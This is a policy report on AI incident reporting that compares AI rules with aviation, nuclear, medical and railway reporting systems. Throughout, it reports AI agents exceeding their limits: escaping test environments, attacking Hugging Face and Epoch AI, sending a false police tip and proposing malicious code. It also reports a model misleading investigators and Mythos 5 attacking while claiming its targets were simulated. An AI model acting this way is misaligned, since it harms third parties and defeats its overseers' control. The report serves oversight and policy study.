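OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack, but it is unclear whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the attack, because it caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. The Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. OpenAI has also signed the Code of Practice, which sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so the Code was probably the stronger reason to report.

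OpenAI also reported a less serious event, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with messages. In September the Commission confirmed that it had received a serious incident report about this. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the event fits none of the categories in the Act. Hennis suggests that OpenAI reported it anyway because the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and because the company had just promised to disclose more. The Commission did not say when it received the report or which article the report came under. The agents had used the wiki in the spring, so the report may have come months later, but outsiders can't tell whether it was late.

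A third OpenAI incident involved RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. According to a Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI therefore reported two incidents that it may not have been required to report, but not the RubyGems incident, which may have been reportable. A vague definition can lead a cautious company to report too much, but it also lets any company argue that it doesn't have to report an incident.

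Near-misses don't appear in the AI Act itself. According to Hennis, they appear three times in the Code, where they can be grounds for a company to reassess its safety framework or update what it has told the AI Office about a model. A signatory should therefore notice and use its near-misses, which is more than the state laws require. But it doesn't have to report each one, so whether a near-miss leads to any change depends on the company that had it.

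Reporting an incident may also not be enough to satisfy the regulator. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that the AI Office had sent companies requests for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic and concerned the summer's break-ins, and that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Other coverage, including Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), calls this an investigation. Constantin adds that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. One reason for doubt is that both companies' models broke out during testing, while the Act mostly regulates AI that companies have put on the market.

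### Washington after October 2026

The US federal government began demanding reports in October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that any developer whose model is involved in an incident must disclose it immediately and quickly repair the damage. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force held its first formal meeting a few days later and put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

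"Must" is a strong word for a demand that no clear law supports. "Immediately" also leaves unclear whether the time to report runs from when an incident happens, when the company finds it or when the company understands it. The state laws at least try to settle this. Anthropic told the police about the false tip in early October, soon after finding it in late September, but the police criticised a delay of roughly two months, which included the time the company took to notice.

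The day after the meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. Their definitions are much broader than the states'. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set or the operator's ability to oversee it, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A control near-miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

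By this definition, OpenAI's message board in May would probably itself have been a control incident. The visa applications would probably qualify too, as Hoefer notes. The near-miss with the Chinese ship would not, because the chatbot gave a wrong answer without exceeding any limit. The definition also excludes incidents caused mainly by an attacker, such as someone who hides commands in an email.

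The agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-proof logs, look for root causes and strengthen controls before they restart a system. They also provide channels for sharing incidents and near-misses with the government. All of this could have helped at OpenAI, where agents went back online within two days of a restart. But the law does not require companies to follow these practices.

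The federal process was still at the design stage in early November, but it could eventually replace much of the state reporting. Each of the three state laws lets developers comply by meeting a federal standard if the state has recognised that standard as at least substantially equivalent. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report. A binding federal rule based on the agencies' definitions would cover many more events than the state laws do.

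### Late and incomplete reports in other industries

Mandatory reports can still arrive late. Medical device manufacturers must report to the FDA within 30 days of learning of a reportable event. In a 2025 *BMJ* study, Everhart and colleagues examined more than 4.4 million of these reports from September 2019 to December 2022.

| Time from the manufacturer learning of the event to the FDA receiving the report | Share of reports |
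|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because of missing or invalid dates | about 15% |

About 600,000 reports were late, and two thirds of those took more than six months. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so a regulator that got those three to report on time could cut the number of late reports by more than half. Averages can also be misleading here, because most manufacturers may report promptly while the public waits half a year to learn about a problem with a particular device. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so one company's backlog could have an even larger effect.

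The study measures delay from when the manufacturer learned of the event, as the law does, so it leaves out any earlier delay. It also leaves out events that manufacturers never reported.

A report can also arrive on time but leave out the most important fact. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. In 2023, companies had to report a serious crash within a day and update the report after ten days. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging.

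Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the day after the crash, according to a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, but Cruise said it had shown the department the full video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

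In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Losing its permits probably cost it far more than either payment.

Regulators could discover the omission because the crash happened on a public street, with a victim, witnesses and video, and because several agencies compared their information. An AI developer that reports an incident in its own test environment may be the only one with the evidence. The states' reporting forms call for the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company could fill in such a form truthfully and still omit a fact as important as the dragging.

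### What investors learn

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have a separate duty to tell investors about significant risks. They must also report a cyberattack to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. No equivalent rule covers AI incidents in general.

A 2026 study matched 307 AI incidents to 21 listed companies and found that the companies' filings identified only four of the incidents, or 1.3%. This doesn't show that the companies broke the law, since a real incident, such as an embarrassing chatbot answer, may make no difference to the value of a company worth a trillion dollars. But investors who rely on filings would learn of almost none of the individual incidents.

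*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applied a looser test by examining whether filings mentioned the kind of harm an incident had caused, even if they didn't mention the incident. Of 9,001 incidents, 2,230 involved at least one company registered with the SEC, and the study analysed 1,901. It sorted the incidents and the warnings in filings into 24 types of risk. Two people checked a sample of 94 matches and agreed in 89 cases that the passage described the harm that had occurred.

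Even with the 24 types grouped into seven broad domains, 42% of incidents had no matching warning in the filings. When a warning about any AI harm counted as a match, 26% still had none. Companies can also list every risk their lawyers can think of, which matches incidents without revealing anything about them. A warning that chatbots "may produce harmful content" would cover thousands of events, and an investor couldn't tell from it whether the company had had one or a hundred.

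### Two reports that no law required

In October 2026, the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents tried to break into the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looking for answers that didn't exist. Trajectory moved them to a copy of the site, but they returned to the real one twice. Nobody was harmed. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how both organisations published their own accounts on the same day in November.

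Trajectory wrote about its own failures, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. A short official form would probably leave out this kind of detail, which another testing firm could use. Epoch asked the industry to get consent before testing on someone's systems, to monitor tests while they run and to report fully afterwards.

Neely argues that each organisation was open because it knew the other would publish. That fits the economic model of reporting, in which a company has little to gain from silence if discovery is almost certain. It also suggests that few others may follow their example. Most near-misses involve no second organisation with its own records and a reason to publish them, and both of these organisations stood to improve their reputations by being open.

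Regardless of harm, the state laws don't cover this case, because they require reports only from companies that train frontier models, and Trajectory only tests them. A developer whose model misbehaves in someone else's test may not find out until the tester tells it, and the developer's own deadline to report would not start until then.

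## How reporting channels are designed

The law requires companies to report very few AI near-misses, so outsiders will hear of the rest only if people choose to report them. The usual model for a voluntary channel is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which grew out of a near-miss that too few pilots heard about. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but nobody had a way to tell pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

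### One report's path through ASRS

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes a similar but milder case in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. While Accascina was flying over California, another radio call cut into a controller's message. Accascina mistook an instruction to stay out of a block of controlled airspace for clearance to enter, and flew through a corner of it. The error had no consequences, but Accascina reported it to ASRS because the same confusion could recur in a more dangerous place.

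Anyone can file a report with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Of the 9,881 reports that arrived in April 2026, two thirds came from pilots, 15% from flight attendants and under 4% from controllers, according to NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026). The FAA pays for the system, but reports go to NASA because the FAA can also fine pilots and suspend their licences. The FAA recognised that its role as regulator would discourage people from trusting a programme it ran, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The analysts are retired controllers, mechanics, and active or retired pilots, and NASA doesn't let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

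NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe what happens to a report:

1. The reporter fills in a form online or on paper. A strip at the top contains the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. They forward reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached.
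3. The analysts combine reports of the same event into one record and choose which records need full analysis. NASA keeps a broad classification of every report, including those it takes no further.
4. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details, and codes the event using standard categories.
5. NASA removes all identifying details and returns the strip to the reporter with a time stamp, normally without keeping a copy.
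6. After a final check, the coded record enters a public database and NASA destroys the original report.

Once NASA has returned the identification strip and destroyed the original report, it has no name to leak or give to a court. Only the reporter can prove who filed the report. The disadvantage is that analysts can't ask the reporter more questions if a similar event a year later makes the old report more interesting.

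The reporter may need that proof to avoid a penalty. The FAA can't use an ASRS report in an enforcement case, except for information about crimes and accidents. It can still learn of a violation in another way and formally find the pilot at fault, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
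- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

The protection can be narrower than pilots expect. The law firm Shackelford describes a ruling that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the waiver didn't apply.

When an aviation safety report describes a hazard that someone could remove, NASA sends an alert, without identifying details, to whoever has authority over the hazard. Urgent hazards go out as Alert Bulletins and others as "For Your Information" notices, and NASA discusses some of both with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. NASA can't order anyone to act. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" on the pavement and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert led the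 FAA to find that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early days and has received more than 2.3 million in total. NASA says it generally receives more than 10,000 a month, though it received 8,846 in February 2026 and 9,881 in April. NASA issued 88 alerts in those two months, or about one for every 213 reports.

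### Compulsory reports from nuclear plants

A company that runs a US nuclear plant must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plant, of certain events within one, four or eight hours, depending on their urgency. It must usually also send a written report within 60 days of discovering the event, giving the causes, the consequences for safety, the planned corrections and any similar events at the same plant. The NRC normally publishes these reports with the plant's name.

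Nuclear plants must report some near-misses too. One category covers conditions that could have prevented a safety system from working, even if nobody needed it at the time. A similar rule for AI would cover the eleven months in which Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractors. That fault caused no known harm, so the state AI laws would probably not have required a report. Companies would also find it much easier to tell whether a safeguard had been working than whether a model had shown a "materially higher" catastrophic risk.

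The NRC stations its own inspectors at nuclear plants, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on what the plants report. AI regulators have no comparable presence at the companies they oversee, so an equally strict reporting duty would be harder to enforce.

Wei and Heim describe reporting systems along seven dimensions, which make it easier to see how ASRS differs from nuclear reporting:

| Dimension | Options | ASRS | US nuclear event reports |
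|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Both |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | Mainly individuals, to NASA | Plant operators, to their regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Mainly safety |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation, near-miss or harm event | Mostly hazards and near-misses | Hazards to harm events |
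| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Open |
| What follows a report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database | Publication, inspection and regulatory action |

Choices about one part of a reporting channel's design limit the choices about other parts. For example, a voluntary system can't easily publish reporters' names, because many people would stop reporting.

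### What nine industries show

Wei and Heim compared nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Mandatory reporting in these industries generally applies to severe harm, and works badly when the threshold is vague. For example, it was unclear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to give the US road safety regulator, and carmakers denied that defects existed or that the problems concerned safety. One carmaker later recalled cars for the problems it had disputed.

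Clear reporting rules can also leave gaps. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. For severe AI incidents, Wei and Heim suggest a short early report that the company can amend later, much as nuclear plants report events by phone first and in writing afterwards. Regulators would then learn of an incident before the company had finished diagnosing it.

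Mandatory reports of severe harm leave out most of the events that people could learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm. Near-miss channels tend to be voluntary, and researchers agree that people should not be punished for reporting their own near-misses. But voluntary channels can fail for lack of interest. The US railway regulator set up a close copy of ASRS, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Companies differ in size, so more than 3% of railway workers may have had access. The railway scheme had the same trusted recipient as ASRS, so a trusted recipient is not enough to ensure that companies take part.

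Who receives the reports matters for reasons beyond reporters' fear of punishment. A regulator may avoid asking for reports that would make its own oversight look bad. Members of the public often don't think of the regulator. In a European survey cited in the longer version of Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. With AI, a deployer such as a bank or an online shop is therefore likely to hear of a problem before the developer does, and the developer before the government.

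One solution is a single reporting point that forwards each case to everyone concerned. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center does this for chemical spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea. US rules on cybersecurity incidents are instead split into at least 45 reporting requirements from 22 federal agencies. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presents FLARE-AI, which lets anyone report a flaw in a general-purpose AI system and sends the report to several recipients. When it launched in July, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

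The nine industries show which designs have lasted, but they are not a fair test of reporting itself. Wei and Heim chose them for their well-established systems, which probably excluded any industry whose system failed completely, and they did not compare costs with benefits.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, an AI governance research centre, recommended seven changes to American and European reporting rules in September 2026. Each addresses a different obstacle to reporting, and most would have mattered in that year's incidents.

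| Obstacle | Recommendation | Case it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Most duties begin only after harm | Make near-misses reportable | OpenAI's discovery of the agents' message board in June |
| Rules focus on products already on the market | Include training, evaluation and internal use | Break-ins during Anthropic's tests |
| The company investigates itself | Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses | METR's six days at OpenAI |
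| Victims can't tell whose agent it was | Require more reliable attribution of agents | The false tip to the Philadelphia police |
| Records may be missing | Specify which data developers must preserve | Customer agreements under which Anthropic keeps no data |
| Reporting can cost more than silence | Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | The two incidents that companies gave METR anonymously |
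| Faults remain and lessons stay private | Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share lessons | OpenAI's restart of its tests on 7 July |

The second recommendation would change the EU's rules more than it would change the state laws, which already cover internal use. The near-miss recommendation would make a much greater difference in the states.

Several of the recommendations work only together. An independent investigator can't reconstruct what happened three months earlier unless the company has kept the records. The investigator also needs the power to decide what to examine, which METR lacked at OpenAI. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, is a possible model. It can't punish anyone, and Wei and Heim note that companies are more willing to take part because it gives them access to information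 about the accident.

### Reporting harm after release

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, proposes adverse-event reporting for AI, modelled partly on how health regulators collect reports of harm from medicines. Agencies such as the FDA already have recall and enforcement powers that cover some AI products, but they often don't know where harm is occurring. Collecting reports from companies and users in one place would help them decide where to use those powers and whether they need new ones.

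The Stanford team would start with mandatory reports of a few narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports of everything else. They argue that a broad or ambiguous duty would produce superficial compliance or many poor reports. This seems to conflict with GovAI's call to make near-misses reportable by law, but nuclear reporting suggests a way to combine the proposals. A narrow duty can still cover near-misses if it lists specific safeguard failures, such as a supposedly sealed test environment that was connected to the internet. Companies could report less clear-cut near-misses voluntarily.

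The proposal concerns AI systems already in use, so by itself it would not have caught the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. It is better suited to faults that show up only across many users, such as a medical model that works badly for one group of patients.

### Open models and agents

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models leave out much of the danger. Their memo, for the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, responds to New York's RAISE Act. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that freely available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

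The developer of a model that anyone can download usually can't see what people do with it. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that build and deploy agents based on such models. They would also judge risk by an agent's autonomy, tools and setting rather than by the computing power used to train the model. By that standard, a small model that can make payments for a hospital could be considered riskier than a large one that only answers questions.

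Supply-chain reporting would help with accidents at identifiable businesses, but it would help less with crimes committed by someone running a model on a private computer, because that person wouldn't report them. The victims and the companies that host the attacked systems would have to report these crimes, often without knowing which model was responsible.

Matias and Zhang identify two further obstacles. There are no agreed standards for reporting or analysing incidents, and models trained by trial and error have incentives to mislead testers and investigators. Anthropic ran into the second problem when it relied too heavily on Claude's explanation of the break-ins. An official form that requires only a company's account of why its model misbehaved could pass that mistake on to a regulator.

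### Too many reports and too few readers

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a counterexample to the common objection that near-miss reporting would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. It receives far more reports than it can study in depth, but manages because screening a report takes much less work than investigating it. If the two analysts who screen each report had each spent ten minutes on it, the reports from April 2026 would have taken about 3,300 hours to screen, or a month's work for roughly 20 people.

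AI could produce many more reports than that if companies forwarded every automated flag. Anthropic's search of its archive alone produced 9.2 million. A workable channel would accept events that a person had judged worth reporting and combine those with the same cause. For example, Anthropic's 20 unwanted visa applications would make one report.

AI could also help sort reports. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) found that, after its instructions were adjusted, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people at least as well as two people agreed with each other on all five incident classification schemes in a pilot sample. But most reports are routine, so a model could agree with people nearly all the time and still miss the one that should lead to an alert.

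Even a modest number of reports needs competent people to read them. Gailmard and colleagues point out that the US government's AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, when Amazon was investing billions in Anthropic alone. Twenty analysts at $200,000 each would cost $4 million a year. A national government can afford that, but it would have used 40% of the institute's budget before anyone investigated a case.

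Finding independent analysts could be harder than paying them. Aviation has many retired pilots and controllers, while most people who understand the newest AI models work for the companies that build them. Former employees may still own shares in those companies. An AI equivalent of ASRS would need stricter rules on conflicts of interest, which would leave it fewer people to choose from.

### Safe harbours and negligence

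Protection for reporters could also let careless companies escape punishment. The aviation waiver limits this danger fairly well because it doesn't apply to accidents or deliberate violations, leaves the finding of fault in place, and still lets the FAA investigate using other evidence. A similar waiver for AI would suit near-misses best, because no victim would lose compensation. It wouldn't cover the attack on Hugging Face, or a decision by executives to continue tests they knew nobody was monitoring properly.

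A pilot's ten-day limit can start when the pilot *should* have become aware of the violation, even if the pilot wasn't. Under this wording, Anthropic would have had to show that it could not reasonably have been expected to find its January break-in before August. The wording would be useful for AI because a company that wanted protection would have a reason to search its records. It has no such reason under California's deadline.

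The five-year rule would be harder to apply to AI companies. A pilot may go a whole career without a violation, but a company that runs millions of AI sessions may have several in a year. If one finding removed its protection for five years, the company would have much less reason to report the next near-miss. A better rule might remove protection only when a company repeats a failure it promised to fix.

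Kolt and colleagues propose wider protection, covering legal liability that arises from taking part in the reporting scheme, which would address companies' fear of lawsuits. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The protection could cover only the report and leave victims free to use the company's original records, so that a company could not hide damaging evidence by putting it in a report.

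### Dangerous details

Some details in a report could help an attacker. The essay *the first 72 hours after a frontier ai incident* proposes sharing them only with people who need them to assess or fix the problem and can keep them secure. It also recommends requiring a specific reason for secrecy and reviewing the decision later. The public could still learn, for example, that a supposedly isolated test had been online for three months and that nobody had checked, which would be enough for another company to inspect its own tests.

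In August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the plan comes from an alliance of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, subject to security limits.

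Accascina, the pilot who clipped the airspace, welcomes the plan but objects that it includes no public equivalent of NASA. Governments would be only "non-controlling observers". Accascina would keep reports confidential but publish their lessons by default. The company involved could correct errors but not decide alone what is safe to publish. Without such a rule, members could treat embarrassment as a security risk, and outsiders would repeat mistakes that members already understood.

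Some AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to privately share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous new capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It was unclear how they used the agreement in practice. A warning shared this way can reach competitors quickly without informing attackers, but it doesn't help regulators, hospitals or small developers outside the group.

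### Pilots and laboratories

The aviation comparison is weakest when the reporter is a company. A pilot who reports a confusing clearance may later fly the same route and benefit from the correction, while an AI company that reports a problem may mainly help its competitors. Wei and Heim add that unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions, and that harm from general-purpose AI can appear in many industries at once. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. Withdrawing or staying silent would then cost them money, but they would first have to agree to join.

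Removing names from incident reports protects AI companies less than it protects pilots. A report that a commercial pilot misheard a controller could come from thousands of people. If only five companies train models of a certain size, the type of test and the date may be enough for a competitor to identify which one filed a report.

Pilots also have more reason than AI companies to want immunity, because the FAA can often learn of a violation without their help. Justin Philip Flores, replying to Accascina's article, points out that air traffic controllers can see aircraft without a report, while the public knew nothing of the summer's AI break-ins until the companies involved chose to disclose them. An AI safe harbour would therefore work better alongside inspections and reliable agent identifiers, which would make it riskier for companies not to report.

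The comparison with aviation's ASRS holds much better for the people who work at AI companies than for the companies themselves. ASRS was built for individuals, and AI engineers, contractors and outside testers far outnumber the companies they work for. Like pilots, they may see a hazard long before it causes an accident. They mostly fear their employer rather than a regulator, so they would need legal protection that covered near-misses and overrode confidentiality agreements. If only six people knew of a problem, a channel might also have to delay an alert or combine it with others to conceal its source, which would be a serious drawback if the danger were urgent.

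A channel like ASRS, which accepts reports of hazards as well as events, could have taken the two OpenAI employees' warning about poor monitoring. An independent analyst could have removed their names and alerted OpenAI. The executives had already rejected the warning from their own staff, so the alert would probably have achieved little unless a regulator received it too. NASA, which runs ASRS, can't order repairs itself, but it can alert the FAA, which can.

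## What organisations learn from reports

A report can change what an organisation does without making anyone safer. Suppose a nurse reports that two drugs come in nearly identical boxes, and the hospital puts up a poster telling staff to read labels carefully. The boxes still look alike, so a tired nurse may still pick up the wrong one. There is fairly good evidence that organisations make changes after receiving reports, but much less evidence that harm then falls.

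### From a report to a lesson

When a report arrives, someone decides how urgent it is and who should deal with it, which is called triage. An investigator then works out what happened and why. The organisation fixes the problem, checks that the fix works, and tells others who could have the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, went through most of these steps in 2026.

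According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Within minutes, the team running the test began checking what the agents had done, and found that one had proposed malicious code for a real open-source project. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the agents' unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July.

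AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations that went beyond their task. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI found no resulting harm. In the most serious case, a human maintainer of the open-source project refused the code. AISI concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

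AISI's first account gave several causes. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and no purpose-built system was monitoring them in real time. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered it quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with the correct instructions, so fixing the mistake would not have been enough.

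A deeper investigation took until 23 October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. These findings support the diagnosis Anthropic reached in September about its own incidents, which it had first treated mainly as an operational failure.

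AISI therefore took an hour to contain the incident, a week to publish a first account and 87 days to publish this diagnosis. The lessons published in August were mainly about controlling internet access and monitoring tests. In October, Järviniemi and colleagues added that testers should treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning includes a claim that nothing is real. A tester who had read only the August report would have learned how to contain such a model, but might still have dismissed its behaviour because of that claim.

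Triage is also harder to compare between AI companies than between hospitals or airlines. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI incidents have no standard classification, so two companies may give the same event very different priorities.

### Airlines learn from frightening near-misses

Airline accidents are hard to hide, so researchers can relate an airline's near-misses to its later accidents without relying on the same reports for both. This makes airlines a good place to study whether learning reduces harm.

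*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined how US airlines' safety changed after accidents and near-misses, using data from 1990 to 2007. It compared each airline with itself at other times, so lasting differences between airlines could not explain the results. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near-misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

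For example, an engine fire that the crew puts out will frighten everyone on board, while a plane that strays onto a runway that happens to be empty may seem like a minor slip, even though both could have killed people. The result fits Dillon and Tinsley's earlier experiments, in which people rated a manager about as highly after a lucky escape as after a success. It also means that collecting more near-miss reports may not help if readers respond only to the frightening ones.

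How much an organisation learns also seems to depend on how varied the causes of its errors are. In *Learning from Complexity* (2002), Haunschild and Sullivan studied accidents and incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. Airlines whose earlier errors had more varied causes had lower accident rates afterwards. Haunschild and Sullivan argue that varied causes make an airline investigate more deeply, instead of settling for a simple answer such as blaming the pilot. The benefit applied mainly to specialist airlines. Generalist airlines learned more from other airlines' experience and from improvements in technology.

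An AI company that files every incident under "misconfiguration" makes its record look uniform and could lose this benefit even if the underlying causes vary. Both airline studies are observational, however, and some of the improvement may be due to inspectors and insurers, who also pay closer attention to an airline after an accident or an alarming near-miss. The studies show that airlines can learn from events, but not how much a reporting system adds, because neither compared airlines that had one with airlines that didn't.

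### A railway yard before and after

The US Confidential Close Call Reporting System allows a more direct test. It was modelled on aviation's ASRS for use on the railways, and few companies joined. The railway regulator tried it at four sites. At each one, a team from the workforce, management and the regulator reviewed the reports, looked for root causes and recommended changes. The sites were also meant to track whether the changes worked and tell employees the results.

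In *Derailments Decrease at a C3RS Site at Midterm* (2013), the regulator reported results from one site about halfway through the trial. The site was moving 31% more cars between incidents than before, so incidents per car had fallen by about 24% (1 − 1/1.31). Relations between workers and managers had improved, and there were fewer disciplinary cases.

This is encouraging, and derailments are a better measure than reports because a derailed car is hard to overlook. But the trial introduced confidential reporting, joint problem-solving and a softer approach to discipline together, and any of these could have reduced incidents. Workers who get on better with their managers might have spoken up even without confidential reporting. The railways and unions involved had also agreed to take part, so the same scheme might achieve less where the two sides distrust each other, and results from one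 site can't show whether it would.

### Hospitals collect more than they investigate

Hospitals have collected far more reports than railways but have shown less benefit from them. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed 43 studies in *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* Eight compared reporting with other ways of finding errors and did not provide strong evidence that reporting was better. The other 35 looked at what reporting changed.

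The review distinguishes two kinds of learning. In single-loop learning, an organisation fixes a problem within its existing way of working, for example by moving the two similar boxes to different shelves. In double-loop learning, it questions that way of working, for example by asking why the hospital buys drugs without consulting the nurses who use them. Stavropoulou and colleagues found some evidence of single-loop learning but very little of double-loop learning. They also found little evidence that patients did better.

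Hospitals have spent a great deal on reporting without good evidence that it makes patients safer. Reporting may still help, because a weak study can easily miss a real improvement. Stavropoulou and colleagues thought it could work better if hospitals defined incidents clearly, put clinical teams rather than a central department in charge of the system, and made it part of a wider safety programme.

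Carl Macrae, who studies how organisations manage risk, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that healthcare had copied aviation's enthusiasm for collecting reports but not the investigations that make them useful. Hospitals came to treat a large number of reports as an achievement, and sometimes as a measure of safety. Macrae thought organisations should use reports mainly to decide what to investigate. A hundred reports of the same problem may reveal little more than the first ten, but a good investigation could find out why it keeps happening.

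Two studies by the US inspector general support this criticism. The 2012 study found that hospitals had made few changes to policy or practice in response to events that staff reported. The 2025 study found that hospitals had investigated few of the harm events they captured, and had made improvements after even fewer.

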